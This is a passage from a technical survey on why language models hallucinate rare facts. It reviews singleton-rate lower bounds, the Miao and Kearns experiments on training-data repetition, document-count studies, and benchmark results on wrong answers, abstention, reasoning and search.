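The theorems set only a minimum on hallucination, so a model can hallucinate far more than they require. Experiments are needed to find out whether the singleton rate also predicts how often trained models make things up. Kalai and Vempala suggested testing the theory on artificial data in which every fact has one standard wording. Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns ran the most direct test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, published in *PNAS* in February 2026. They built training sets with different singleton rates, trained small models on them and counted the false statements.

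### How repetition sets the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns took 20,000 film records from the IMDb database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They gave each record a random number of copies from a Pareto distribution, a power law in which a value of at least x has probability x^(−γ) when the smallest possible value is 1. They then drew 5,000 training examples from all the copies. When γ is low, a few records have so many copies that they fill most of the training set, leaving few singletons. Singletons are common when γ is high, because nearly every record then has only one copy.

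At γ = 1.5, for example, if we round each value down, about 65% of records get one copy, 16% get two and 19% get three or more. With 10,000 records and 10,000 independent draws from their copies, the expected singleton rate is 27.6%, almost exactly the 27.65% Miao and Kearns report for a later dataset of that size.

They also tried Zipf, normal and Poisson distributions. The last two spread the copies more evenly, so changing their settings varied the singleton rate only within a narrow range.

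### Word-pair models and the slope of one half

A word-pair model chooses each item in a record based only on the item before it. It produces false records by splicing true ones. If two films in the training data share a director, the model may give the first film the genre and year of the second. Miao and Kearns counted a generated record as a hallucination if it was not on their list of true records.

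The hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%. If miscalibration stayed constant, the lower bound would rise twice as fast, by one point per point of singleton rate. But Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration, which is subtracted in the bound, also rose with the singleton rate. At a singleton rate of 100%, a hallucination rate of 50% is compatible with the theorem if miscalibration is at least 0.5, or somewhat less if we include the sampling term. Miao and Kearns treat that term as negligible, but it is about 0.09 for 5,000 examples and 99% confidence.

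Miscalibration rises because the model learns the frequencies in its sample, which give no probability to unseen records. With more singletons, unseen records hold more of the true probability. The model produces some new combinations by splicing, but much of its output repeats records it has seen. If no two records shared an item, the model could not splice. It would then reproduce its training records and never hallucinate, even at a singleton rate of 100%, and its miscalibration would cancel the singleton rate in the bound.

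The slope of one half is therefore specific to these records and this type of model. Models that used more than one previous item hallucinated less at the same singleton rate, although the general relationship stayed the same.

The highest singleton rates raise a separate problem because they require some way of choosing examples other than independent draws. With 5,000 independent draws from 20,000 records, the expected singleton rate is at most about 78%, which it reaches when all records are equally common. If a training set instead contains 5,000 different records out of 20,000 equally common ones, its singleton rate is 100% but its missing mass is only 75%. A calibrated model would have to hallucinate at a rate of about 75%, not 100%. The results are a cleaner test of the theorem at lower singleton rates, where independent draws are possible.

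### Transformers fine-tuned on biographies

In the preprint, Miao and Kearns reported the same relationship for existing language models that received the facts in their prompts. For the journal article, they fine-tuned four pretrained transformers, meaning that they trained them further on new data. The models were T5-small, T5-large, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, all with fewer than a billion parameters.

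For the new data, Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 biographies of invented people, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. They drew the attributes from lists of very different lengths, such as 100,000 names and 174 majors, and wrote up the facts using four sets of sentence templates. Each training set had 10,000 examples, and the singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%.

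Miao and Kearns measured errors in two ways. The hallucination rate is the share of false statements when the model writes freely. Inaccuracy is the share of wrong answers when the model completes a prompt such as "[Name]'s birthday is". A model can have a low hallucination rate but high inaccuracy, because in free writing it can choose people whose facts it has learned well.

Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster, hallucinated less and were more accurate, as the theorem predicts. But because the number of training examples was fixed, changing the singleton rate also changed other causes of error. By the calculation above, the 10,000 examples cover about 4,500 different people at a singleton rate of 27.65%, and nearly 10,000 at 99.8%. The second model therefore has more than twice as many people to store and, on average, less than half as many examples of each. Both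 differences would cause errors about people in the training data, and the theorem does not imply that those errors are unavoidable.

The dataset with 99.8% singletons is particularly hard to interpret. Drawing independently from 10,000 equally common biographies would produce a singleton rate of 36.8%, so Miao and Kearns must have assembled this dataset differently. It contains at least 9,980 different biographies. If the full set of true biographies is the 10,000 they generated, at most 20 are missing. If those 10,000 are also equally common, the missing mass is close to zero, whereas the Good–Turing estimate would be 99.8%. Nearly all the errors that models made after training on this dataset would then have been avoidable.

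### Repeating a small share of the examples

According to the theorem, a developer can lower the minimum hallucination rate by making the model less calibrated, without collecting more facts. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating some of the training examples. They correctly kept the original singleton rate as the measure of rare facts, since the extra copies are not new draws from the world.

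For the word-pair models, Miao and Kearns added extra counts for the word pairs in k of the 5,000 training examples. With k = 312, about 6% of the examples, the hallucination rate fell by half in some cases. The effect was largest when the singleton rate was high. Miscalibration rose at first, then returned to its original level as k approached 5,000, because adding the same count for every example leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

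Miao and Kearns trained the transformers normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated between 5% and 30% of the examples, chosen at random, five or ten times. With T5-small and a singleton rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times lowered the hallucination rate by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high.

Although only 5% of the biographies are repeated, the copies make up a third of the enlarged dataset, because repeating 500 biographies ten times adds 5,000 examples to the original 10,000. If the model then reproduced the repeated biographies correctly in a third of its output and otherwise wrote as before, its hallucination rate would drop by a third through copying alone.

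The same calculation comes close to the best results in Miao and Kearns's cost analysis. Hallucination fell by up to 38% at 1.5 times the original training cost, and by up to 62% at 2.5 times. If cost is proportional to the number of training examples, copies make up 33% of the examples in the first case and 60% in the second.

Miao and Kearns attribute the reduction to a shift in confidence rather than to simple memorization. After the repetition, the model put more of its probability on high-confidence statements, so it generated fewer uncertain ones. This explanation may be right, but a model that mostly copied the repeated biographies would show the same shift. Miao and Kearns acknowledge the risk that a model could keep repeating those facts when it writes freely.

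Repetition did little to improve answers to direct questions. Inaccuracy dipped slightly after the intervention and then settled at about its earlier level. Miao and Kearns conclude that repetition does not compromise accuracy, but inaccuracy kept falling without repetition, so the model ended up less accurate than it would have been with normal training. Inaccuracy is the more relevant measure for someone who asks about a particular person.

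The effect on hallucination also depended on the model and on when the repetition took place:

| Models | Repetition at the start | Repetition at the end | Repetition at both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small and T5-large | Little or no change | Lower hallucination | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 medium and large | Hallucination lower by 8–10% | Higher hallucination | Little or no change |

Late repetition thus made both GPT-2 models worse, which copying alone cannot explain. GPT-2, like most current language models, continues a text, whereas T5 has a separate component for reading its input. The GPT-2 results are therefore the better guide to current models, and they show a smaller benefit. They also conflict with the article's closing advice to repeat examples in the final stage of fine-tuning.

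The introduction mentions significant reductions in 6 of 8 configurations, but the significance test in the results section does not concern hallucination rates. It is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. Miao and Kearns applied it to miscalibration at different levels of probability, before and after repetition, and to a related measure. They found significant changes in all eight configurations except those with a repetition factor of 1. This is good evidence that repetition changed the models' probabilities, but it does not establish that the drop in hallucination was significant in six configurations.

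Random selection may also waste copies on facts that the model already knows well. Miao and Kearns suggest repeating only the singletons and expect this to work better, but they leave testing it to future work. Repeating singletons could reduce avoidable errors but would not supply the missing facts.

### A measurable substitute for miscalibration

A developer cannot calculate miscalibration for a real model without knowing the true frequencies. Miao and Kearns propose a substitute that uses only the training data and the model's own probabilities. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the direction that ordinary training minimizes, it is

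KL = Σ p̂(x) log(p̂(x)/g(x)),

where p̂(x) is the share of training examples that state x and g(x) is the probability that the model generates it. The divergence is zero when the model reproduces the training frequencies exactly.

Miao and Kearns sketch a proof of a lower bound on hallucination that uses this divergence, and they describe it as a practical analog of the original theorem. But a bound cannot hold in general if it simply replaces miscalibration with a function of the divergence that is zero when the divergence is zero. A model that repeats random training examples has zero divergence, so at a singleton rate of 0.40 such a bound would imply that it hallucinates about 40% of the time, but it never hallucinates.

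The original theorem avoids this contradiction because it compares the model with the true distribution, which includes facts that the training data lack. A proof that replaces the true distribution with the training sample has to account for the distance between the two. This distance is at least the missing mass, since the sample gives unseen facts no probability. Subtracting that distance cancels the singleton rate and leaves no useful lower bound. A valid version would need a further assumption to exclude models that mostly repeat what they have seen.

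In fact, a small divergence in this direction guarantees a low hallucination rate. If the training data contain no falsehoods, then

hallucination rate ≤ 1 − e^(−KL),

with the divergence in natural units. At a divergence of 0.1, the model can hallucinate at most 9.5% of the time. The reason is that a model with a small divergence must give most of its probability to statements in its training data.

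The divergence is still a reasonable way to monitor how far repetition moves a model from its original training data. When Miao and Kearns repeated examples in their experiments, it rose with miscalibration. But a developer should not subtract it from the singleton rate and treat the result as an error floor.

### From small simulations towards pretraining

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* describes this evidence as a series of simulations, which is fair. Miao and Kearns chose the frequencies themselves, and invented biographies have a much simpler structure than ordinary text. Their transformers were small and had learned English before training on the biographies. Miao and Kearns acknowledge that the results may not hold for other kinds of facts, and that heavy repetition could make a model worse at learning rules such as those of arithmetic.

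*PNAS* names Kalai and Vempala as the article's reviewers, and Miao and Kearns thank both for discussions. Kalai and colleagues cite the work as an empirical follow-up to the 2024 theorem. Kalai and Vempala were well qualified to check how the experiments used their theorem, but they had an interest in the theorem's success, so replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues removed one of the limits by training models from scratch. Their standard model had 44 million parameters and learned from invented biographies with six attributes per person. They tested it on each person using wordings it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed just by reciting a memorized sentence.

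The models learned in three phases. First, they quickly learned how common each attribute was overall, such as the share of people born in each city. Performance then stayed flat for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During this plateau, the models developed the internal connections needed to look up an attribute from a name. They learned facts about individuals only after the plateau.

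Zucchet and colleagues then varied how often each person appeared, making the frequency of the i-th most common person proportional to i^(−α). The plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8. Seeing some people often helped the model develop its look-up mechanism, which it could then use for everyone. But after the plateau, the model took longer to learn about rare people because they appeared less often. Training first on a small group and then on everyone avoided much of this trade-off and left the model with more knowledge at the end. The frequencies of facts therefore affect how well a model learns what is in its data, as well as how much is missing from the data.

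Miao and Kearns also tested the models on people who never appeared in training. A learner with no information about someone should assign each possible birth date a probability equal to its overall frequency. During the plateau, the models did roughly this. As soon as they began to learn about individuals, they also became overconfident about people absent from the training data, giving high probability to wrong answers. Their confidence was lower on average for these people than for those in the training data.

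This overconfidence barely changes the error rate of a model that must answer, since almost any guess at the birthday of someone absent from the training data is wrong. But it makes abstention harder, because the model's confidence is a less reliable guide to when it should say "I don't know". It is also evidence that trained models are not always calibrated on unseen facts. However, these models were trained repeatedly on the same people, so training did little to penalize overconfidence about new names. A single pass through web text should penalize it more, because new names appear constantly.

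Fine-tuning also introduces errors. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in the old biographies helped only partly. The damage seemed to come mainly from changes to the layers that store facts, since the look-up mechanism remained stable.

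*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) presents a way to measure this kind of damage. The researchers first teach a model invented facts, then fine-tune it on questions about a mixture of known and unknown facts. They vary the share of unknown facts and test the model on a third group, which it learned at the start but did not practise during fine-tuning. If accuracy on that group drops, the model is making errors about facts it once knew. Miao and Kearns cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which hallucination rose linearly as models learned new facts. Because Miao and Kearns also used fine-tuning to teach their models the biographies, some of the errors they counted may have this cause.

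As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the singleton experiments at the scale of pretraining. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) comes somewhat closer by further training several existing language models on text with controlled frequencies. Each person appears in 40 sentences. A weak association between a person and an institution appears in two of them, and a strong one appears in two to 28. The researchers measure how much the difference in frequency makes a model prefer the wrong person when two people share some facts. Since the weak association appears twice, none of these facts is a singleton. The experiment tests whether a common association can override a rarer one that the model has also seen, and any errors it finds would be avoidable.

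## What language models now do on rare facts

Miao and Kearns chose how often each fact appeared in their training data, but for a model trained on web text, researchers have to count. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted for several pretraining datasets and compared the results with the models' answers. Their models are now several generations old, but the main tests of factual recall in use today have no such counts.

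### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal and colleagues used a program to find the people, places and other entities mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of text. For each question in two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they then counted the documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the one in the answer. For example, a document is relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentions Dante and Florence.

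Such a document may not say where Dante was born. The researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Only 33% of these contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information.

Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly at around ten relevant documents and more than 55% at around 10,000. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions were not harder in themselves. For facts with fewer than five relevant documents, the number of documents that mention the question's main entity did not predict accuracy. A model trained on a great deal of text about someone can still get a fact about them wrong if the text hardly ever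 states it, as expected for arbitrary facts.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of C4, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on common facts but hardly changed on rare ones, because the first model had already got most of the rare ones wrong. Some of those facts may have been absent from the training data, since many relevant documents don't contain the answer. The rest were in the data, so those errors were avoidable, but a single training pass didn't prevent them.

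Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with no relevant documents, because a count of zero probably meant that the program had missed an entity. This was sensible, but it removed the questions most likely to concern facts absent from training. Their accuracy curves therefore show how models learn rare facts but do not measure the missing mass.

### A projection of a quintillion parameters

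On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of BLOOM models rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of their size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong system built for the task, though their introduction gives a lower figure of 10¹⁵ for competitive accuracy. They also expected more data to help little, because different datasets contain much the same facts. The rank correlation of document counts between any two of the five datasets they compared was 0.87 to 0.97.

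The projection has been a poor forecast of what it would take to answer obscure questions. A model with 10¹⁸ parameters would be more than five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model and would fill an exabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. No such model exists, yet accuracy has risen quickly. On AA-Omniscience, which tests specialist knowledge without search, the best models answered 39% of the questions correctly in November 2025 and 67% in September 2026.

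These scores don't refute the line. AA-Omniscience uses different questions, and nobody knows how many training documents support each answer. The line described one family of models that had made few passes over their data, and Kandpal and colleagues suggested that more passes or a different training objective might help. The measured capacity of about 2 bits per parameter implies that storing rare facts takes far fewer than 10¹⁸ parameters. BLOOM probably improved slowly because it learned little from a few exposures, rather than because it lacked space.

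### Correct, wrong and unanswered

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reported wrong answers and abstentions separately in *SimpleQA Verified*. They selected 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, removed duplicates and corrected faulty answers. A typical question is how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season. The table gives their results for models from 2025 without search. The last column and the share of wrong answers are calculated from their figures.

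| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2% | 73.8% | 16.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.2% | 32.0% | 57.8% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 21.4% | 66.1% | 63.1% |
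| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 45.9% |

GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both answered 10.2% of the questions correctly. But GPT-5 Nano gave less than half as many wrong answers because it declined 57.8% of the questions, while Flash Lite declined only 16.0%.

This works only if a model mostly declines questions it would get wrong. If Flash Lite had declined questions at random until it attempted as few as GPT-5 Nano, its correct answers would have dropped to about 5%. GPT-5 Nano must therefore have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong, unless it could have answered more questions correctly than Flash Lite and declined some that it would have got right.

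The ranking of two models by error rate can depend on whether declined questions are counted. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 43.7% of all questions, compared with 23.1% for GPT-5 Mini. Among the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 was wrong 46.2% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 57.2%. Declining a question the model would have got wrong always lowers its error rate over all questions. The rate over attempted questions ignores declined ones, so a model that attempts few questions can still have a high error rate if it gets a large share of them wrong.

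The error rate per attempted answer is the better guide to whether you should believe a particular answer from a model. The error rate per question measures how often a model gives false answers across everything people ask, and it is the rate used in the theorem by Kalai and colleagues.

These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter errors. When they had a choice of questions, Haas and colleagues kept those that three earlier models had all got wrong. They also removed 809 questions because the reference pages belonged to publishers that restrict AI training on their content. Facts that appear only on such sites are among the most likely to be missing from training data, so the test probably contains fewer of them than the original SimpleQA.

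### The newest results

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a larger test with 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. They designed the questions so that only an expert would know the answers. The instructions tell the model that it is better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always abstains scores zero. When the test appeared in November 2025, a score of zero would have ranked fourth among 36 models.

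Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which uses a third denominator. They divide the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. A hallucination rate of 86% therefore means that 86% of those responses were wrong answers, not that 86% of all the model's answers were false.

Any two of the score, the accuracy and the hallucination rate determine the shares of correct and wrong answers. The table's 2025 figures come from Jackson and colleagues. The April 2026 figures combine scores from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, with hallucination rates from bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026). The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of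 rounding.

| Model | Date | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

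In October, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54 compared with Fable 5.1's 46, because it gave far fewer wrong answers. Carbon scores higher than Fable 5.1 only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a correct one.

Abstention can improve from one version of a model to the next while knowledge stays about the same. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro at 56% accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 55%. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the newer model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower. That rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, about 45% for both models, so the share of all questions answered wrongly fell by about 17 percentage points. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability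 benchmark* attributes Gemini 3 Pro's earlier leading score mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 points above that of the previous leader.

Models may have trained on some of the questions, because Jackson and colleagues published a tenth of the original set. This doesn't seem to have inflated the scores much. On the new version, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

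### Larger and smaller models of one family

On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more than five times as many questions correctly as Flash Lite, and GPT-5 answered five times as many as GPT-5 Nano. The developers have not published the sizes of these models, and the models in a family may also differ in their training. If the training text was largely the same, most of the facts that only the large models got right must have been available to the small ones too, and the small models' errors on those facts would be avoidable.

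Size has a less consistent effect on wrong answers. Within the Gemini family, wrong answers fell from 73.8% to 43.6% as the models grew, because all three attempted most questions. Within the GPT-5 family, they rose from 23.1% for GPT-5 Mini to 43.7% for GPT-5, which answered far more questions correctly but seldom declined to answer. Jackson and colleagues also found that larger models with published weights were more accurate but did not reliably hallucinate less.

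In September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard for the older question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. This means that almost all of its responses that weren't correct were abstentions or partly correct answers. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate because it often declines to answer, even if it knows relatively little.

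Larger models have a clearer advantage when answers are longer. HalluHard, a test described in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, uses conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Without search, the average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5 Nano and 71.8% for GPT-5. For Claude models, it fell from 79.5% for Haiku, the smallest, to 60% for Opus, the largest. These rates are not comparable with error rates on single questions because each answer contains many claims.

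### Reasoning and stored facts

Reasoning cannot supply an arbitrary fact that the training data lacked. But a model may have stored a fact and still fail to produce it when asked directly. In that case, writing intermediate text before answering can help.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this with models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off. Because the parameters are the same in both modes, any gain must come from better use of what the model has already stored, apart from lucky guesses. They used SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy was as follows:

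| What the model produces before its answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reasoning off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated to the usual length | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Its own reasoning, keeping only text with correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Most of the gain on a single attempt came from meaningless filler, which gives the model more steps of computation before it answers. On SimpleQA Verified, however, performance declined once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

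The content of the reasoning also mattered. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, it answered incorrectly. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. Gekhman and colleagues then turned reasoning off and gave the model the same list with the answer removed, and it again answered correctly. Filler text of the same length did not work. Related facts seem to make a stored fact easier to recall.

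Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised this share for all three models they tested, and in some cases nearly doubled it. They take this as evidence that reasoning lets models recall knowledge they otherwise could not reach. However, a correct answer among 100 may be luck. A model that guessed dates at random would hit a given birthday at least once in 100 attempts about 24% of the time. The questions from EntityQuestions have many possible answers, which makes lucky guesses less likely, and accuracy on a single attempt also rose.

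Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were correct when all the checked facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of this gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts in the reasoning and wrong final answers. A smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. The last row of the table shows what a developer could gain by discarding reasoning with false facts, but that gain relies on information from outside the model because the checker used web search.

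These experiments switch reasoning on and off in finished models, and there is less evidence on training models to recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they can by default. Telling GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to think step by step improved its recall by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The same instruction did not help on mathematics, for which developers had already trained such models to reason. Ma and Hewitt also report that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can improve its recall of stored knowledge. Neither question set consists mainly of rare facts, so the gain on singletons could be larger or smaller.

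It is hard to tell from a wrong answer whether a model lacks the fact or has it but fails to recall it. Gekhman and others found earlier that a model can encode a fact and still fail to produce it in a very large number of attempts. One remedy is to test facts that the training data almost certainly contained. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test in which Wikipedia supports every answer. A wrong answer on that test probably reflects a failure to learn or recall the fact, which better training or reasoning could in principle correct.

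### What search adds

Search helps language models most with rare facts, which they recall least well. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models three Wikipedia paragraphs selected by a simple keyword search, accuracy on Natural Questions improved at every level of frequency, especially for rare facts. When the researchers instead supplied the paragraph containing the answer, the models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people did.

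Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect results on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools such as search. Google's AI-written search summaries scored lower in a separate test. According to The Decoder, the company Oumi ran all the original SimpleQA questions through Google's search engine for the *New York Times*. The summaries were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble real searches. Oumi also checked the answers with an AI model, which can make mistakes.

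None of this contradicts the theorems, which cover models with no information beyond their training data. A page that states the answer supplies what was missing. For arbitrary facts with k equally likely answers, the simple floor for a system that must answer becomes

expected error rate ≥ (1 − 1/k) × probability that neither the training data nor the searchable text states the fact.

Suppose 20% of birthday questions concern people absent from the training data, and the model can search text that states 90% of those birthdays. The minimum error rate then drops from about 20% to about 2%. The model makes additional, avoidable errors if it fails to find the right page or misreads it.

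Such failures are common. In Oumi's test, Google found the website that lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but its summary stated that there was no record of his induction. In another case, it found the right tourism site but named the wrong river. It also gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum after drawing on sources that disagreed. Even correct answers were often hard to check. In the February round, the linked pages did not fully support 56% of them.

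On HalluHard, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to about 30%. On research questions, its rate of reference errors fell from 38.6% to 7%, so it still sometimes cited sources that did not exist. The rate of claims that the cited source did not support fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5%.

When search finds nothing, the model must either guess or abstain, as it would without search. The tests above provide little evidence about this case because their questions came from published sources. Questions about a stranger's lunch or an unrecorded birthday would be a better test, since no search could find the answers and any system that gave one would be making it up.

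### Error rates and singleton rates

None of these studies compares a deployed model's error rate with a singleton rate measured in its own training data. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe failures on rare knowledge as still poorly characterized. Kandpal and colleagues come closest, because they counted documents in BLOOM's and GPT-Neo's training data. But they did not calculate a singleton rate, and most of the TriviaQA questions concern facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents.

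Their counts are also too rough for estimating a singleton rate. Suppose each relevant document has a one-in-three chance of actually containing the answer, independently of the others. A fact with one relevant document then has a 33% chance of being a true singleton, while a fact with two or three has a 44% chance. These errors matter little when comparing ten documents with 10,000, but they could badly distort the rate.

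Properly comparing a model's error rate with a singleton rate would require the full training data, which the developers of most leading models keep private, and a way to recognize the same fact in different words. It would also require test questions drawn in proportion to how often each fact comes up in text. SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience select questions for difficulty instead, so their error rates would not be comparable with a singleton rate even if the training data were public.

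## Assumptions the theorems share, and how real text departs from them

The theorems about rarely seen facts treat the training data as independent draws from a fixed distribution, and most also assume that unseen facts cannot be inferred from that data. They differ in what they bound and in which assumption the result most depends on.

| Theorem | What it bounds from below | Main assumptions | What removes the bound |
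|---|---|---|---|
| Simple floor | Error of a learner that must answer | Arbitrary facts; test questions as frequent as in training | Abstention |
| Feldman | Extra error from not fitting singletons | Nothing reveals how common an item is | Labels that other examples determine |
| Brown and colleagues | Training data a model must store, in bits | Independent sources; accuracy very close to the best possible | Many examples from each source |
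| Kalai and Vempala | Share of generated documents that contain a falsehood | Unseen statements equally likely to be true and equally frequent | Miscalibration as large as the singleton rate |
| Kalai and colleagues | Error rate on questions | Arbitrary facts with one wording each; same questions as in training | Abstaining much more often than the training text |
| Das and Srivastava | Hallucination rate at a given innovation rate | Unseen statements equally likely to be true | Repeating only statements from the training data |

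Some of the ways real text violates these assumptions change the lower bound on errors, while others only distort the singleton rate we use to estimate it.

### Partly predictable facts

Suppose a learner has never read what someone's first language is, but can guess it correctly 30% of the time from the person's name and hometown. If it must answer, it is wrong on 70% of such facts instead of nearly all. If the missing mass is 20%, the floor drops from about 20% to 14%. In general, the floor is the sum of p(1−q) over the unseen facts, where p is the probability that a fact comes up and q is the probability of its most likely answer, given the training data.

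To keep its error rate down to 70%, the learner has to give the most likely answer every time. A calibrated model gives that answer only as often as it is true. Suppose the most likely language has a probability of 30% and the other 70% is spread evenly over 70 languages. A model that samples from these probabilities picks the most likely language 30% of the time and is right in 30% of those cases, which gives correct answers for 9% of the unseen facts. The other languages add 0.7%. The calibrated model is therefore wrong on about 90% of the unseen facts, 20 points more than the best guesser.

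Partial predictability thus lowers the floor, but it weakens Kalai and Vempala's theorem more than it lowers the floor. The factor r in their relaxed version measures how many times likelier the most predictable unseen statement is to be true than the average one. In their lunch example, at most one in a million unseen claims is true. If one person's unreported lunch can be guessed with 30% confidence, r is at least 300,000, and the error term grows from 0.0003 to 90. The bound then gives no information, although one predictable lunch barely affects how often a model hallucinates.

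Kalai and Vempala leave the lunches of people who eat the same thing in the same place every day out of their set of factoids. This is reasonable as long as whoever applies the theorem also leaves those lunches out of the singleton count. The resulting bound covers only the arbitrary facts.

### Facts implied by other facts

A statement can be absent from the training data and still follow from it. The post about Alexa Wilkins's lunch at Salumeria, for example, implies that she has eaten there at some point. Kalai and Vempala mention this as a limitation, because their model treats the two statements as separate facts.

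In Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, a person's employer determines the city of work. Suppose 10% of questions ask for a city of work that the training text never states, but for half of those questions the text names the person's employer and says where the employer is. A learner can answer that half by combining the two statements, so the lower bound on the error rate is 5% rather than 10%. An estimate based on the singleton rate for statements about cities would still be 10%. A model that has learned both statements but fails to combine them makes an avoidable error.

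Real documents also contain many facts, whereas the 2024 theorem allows one per document. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that having several facts in a document might make a model less likely to hallucinate, in which case their lower bounds would not apply. They don't estimate the size of this effect.

### True statements that nobody has made before

A learner can also reach new truths through rules. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* mentions that in 2026 a language model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials. No training text stated the counterexample, but anyone can check it by calculation. The singleton bounds don't cover such systematic facts. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination even while the model keeps producing new statements.

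Scientific hypotheses fall between sums, which follow from rules, and birthdays, which are arbitrary, because existing data make some hypotheses plausible without settling whether they are true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* therefore divides the unseen statements into two groups. Each statement in the first group, called the frontier, is true with a probability between α and β. The rest are arbitrary, and almost all are false. When a model draws on the frontier, the expected number of true statements per false one is between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β). If every frontier statement is equally likely to be true or false, the model produces on average one false statement for each true one.

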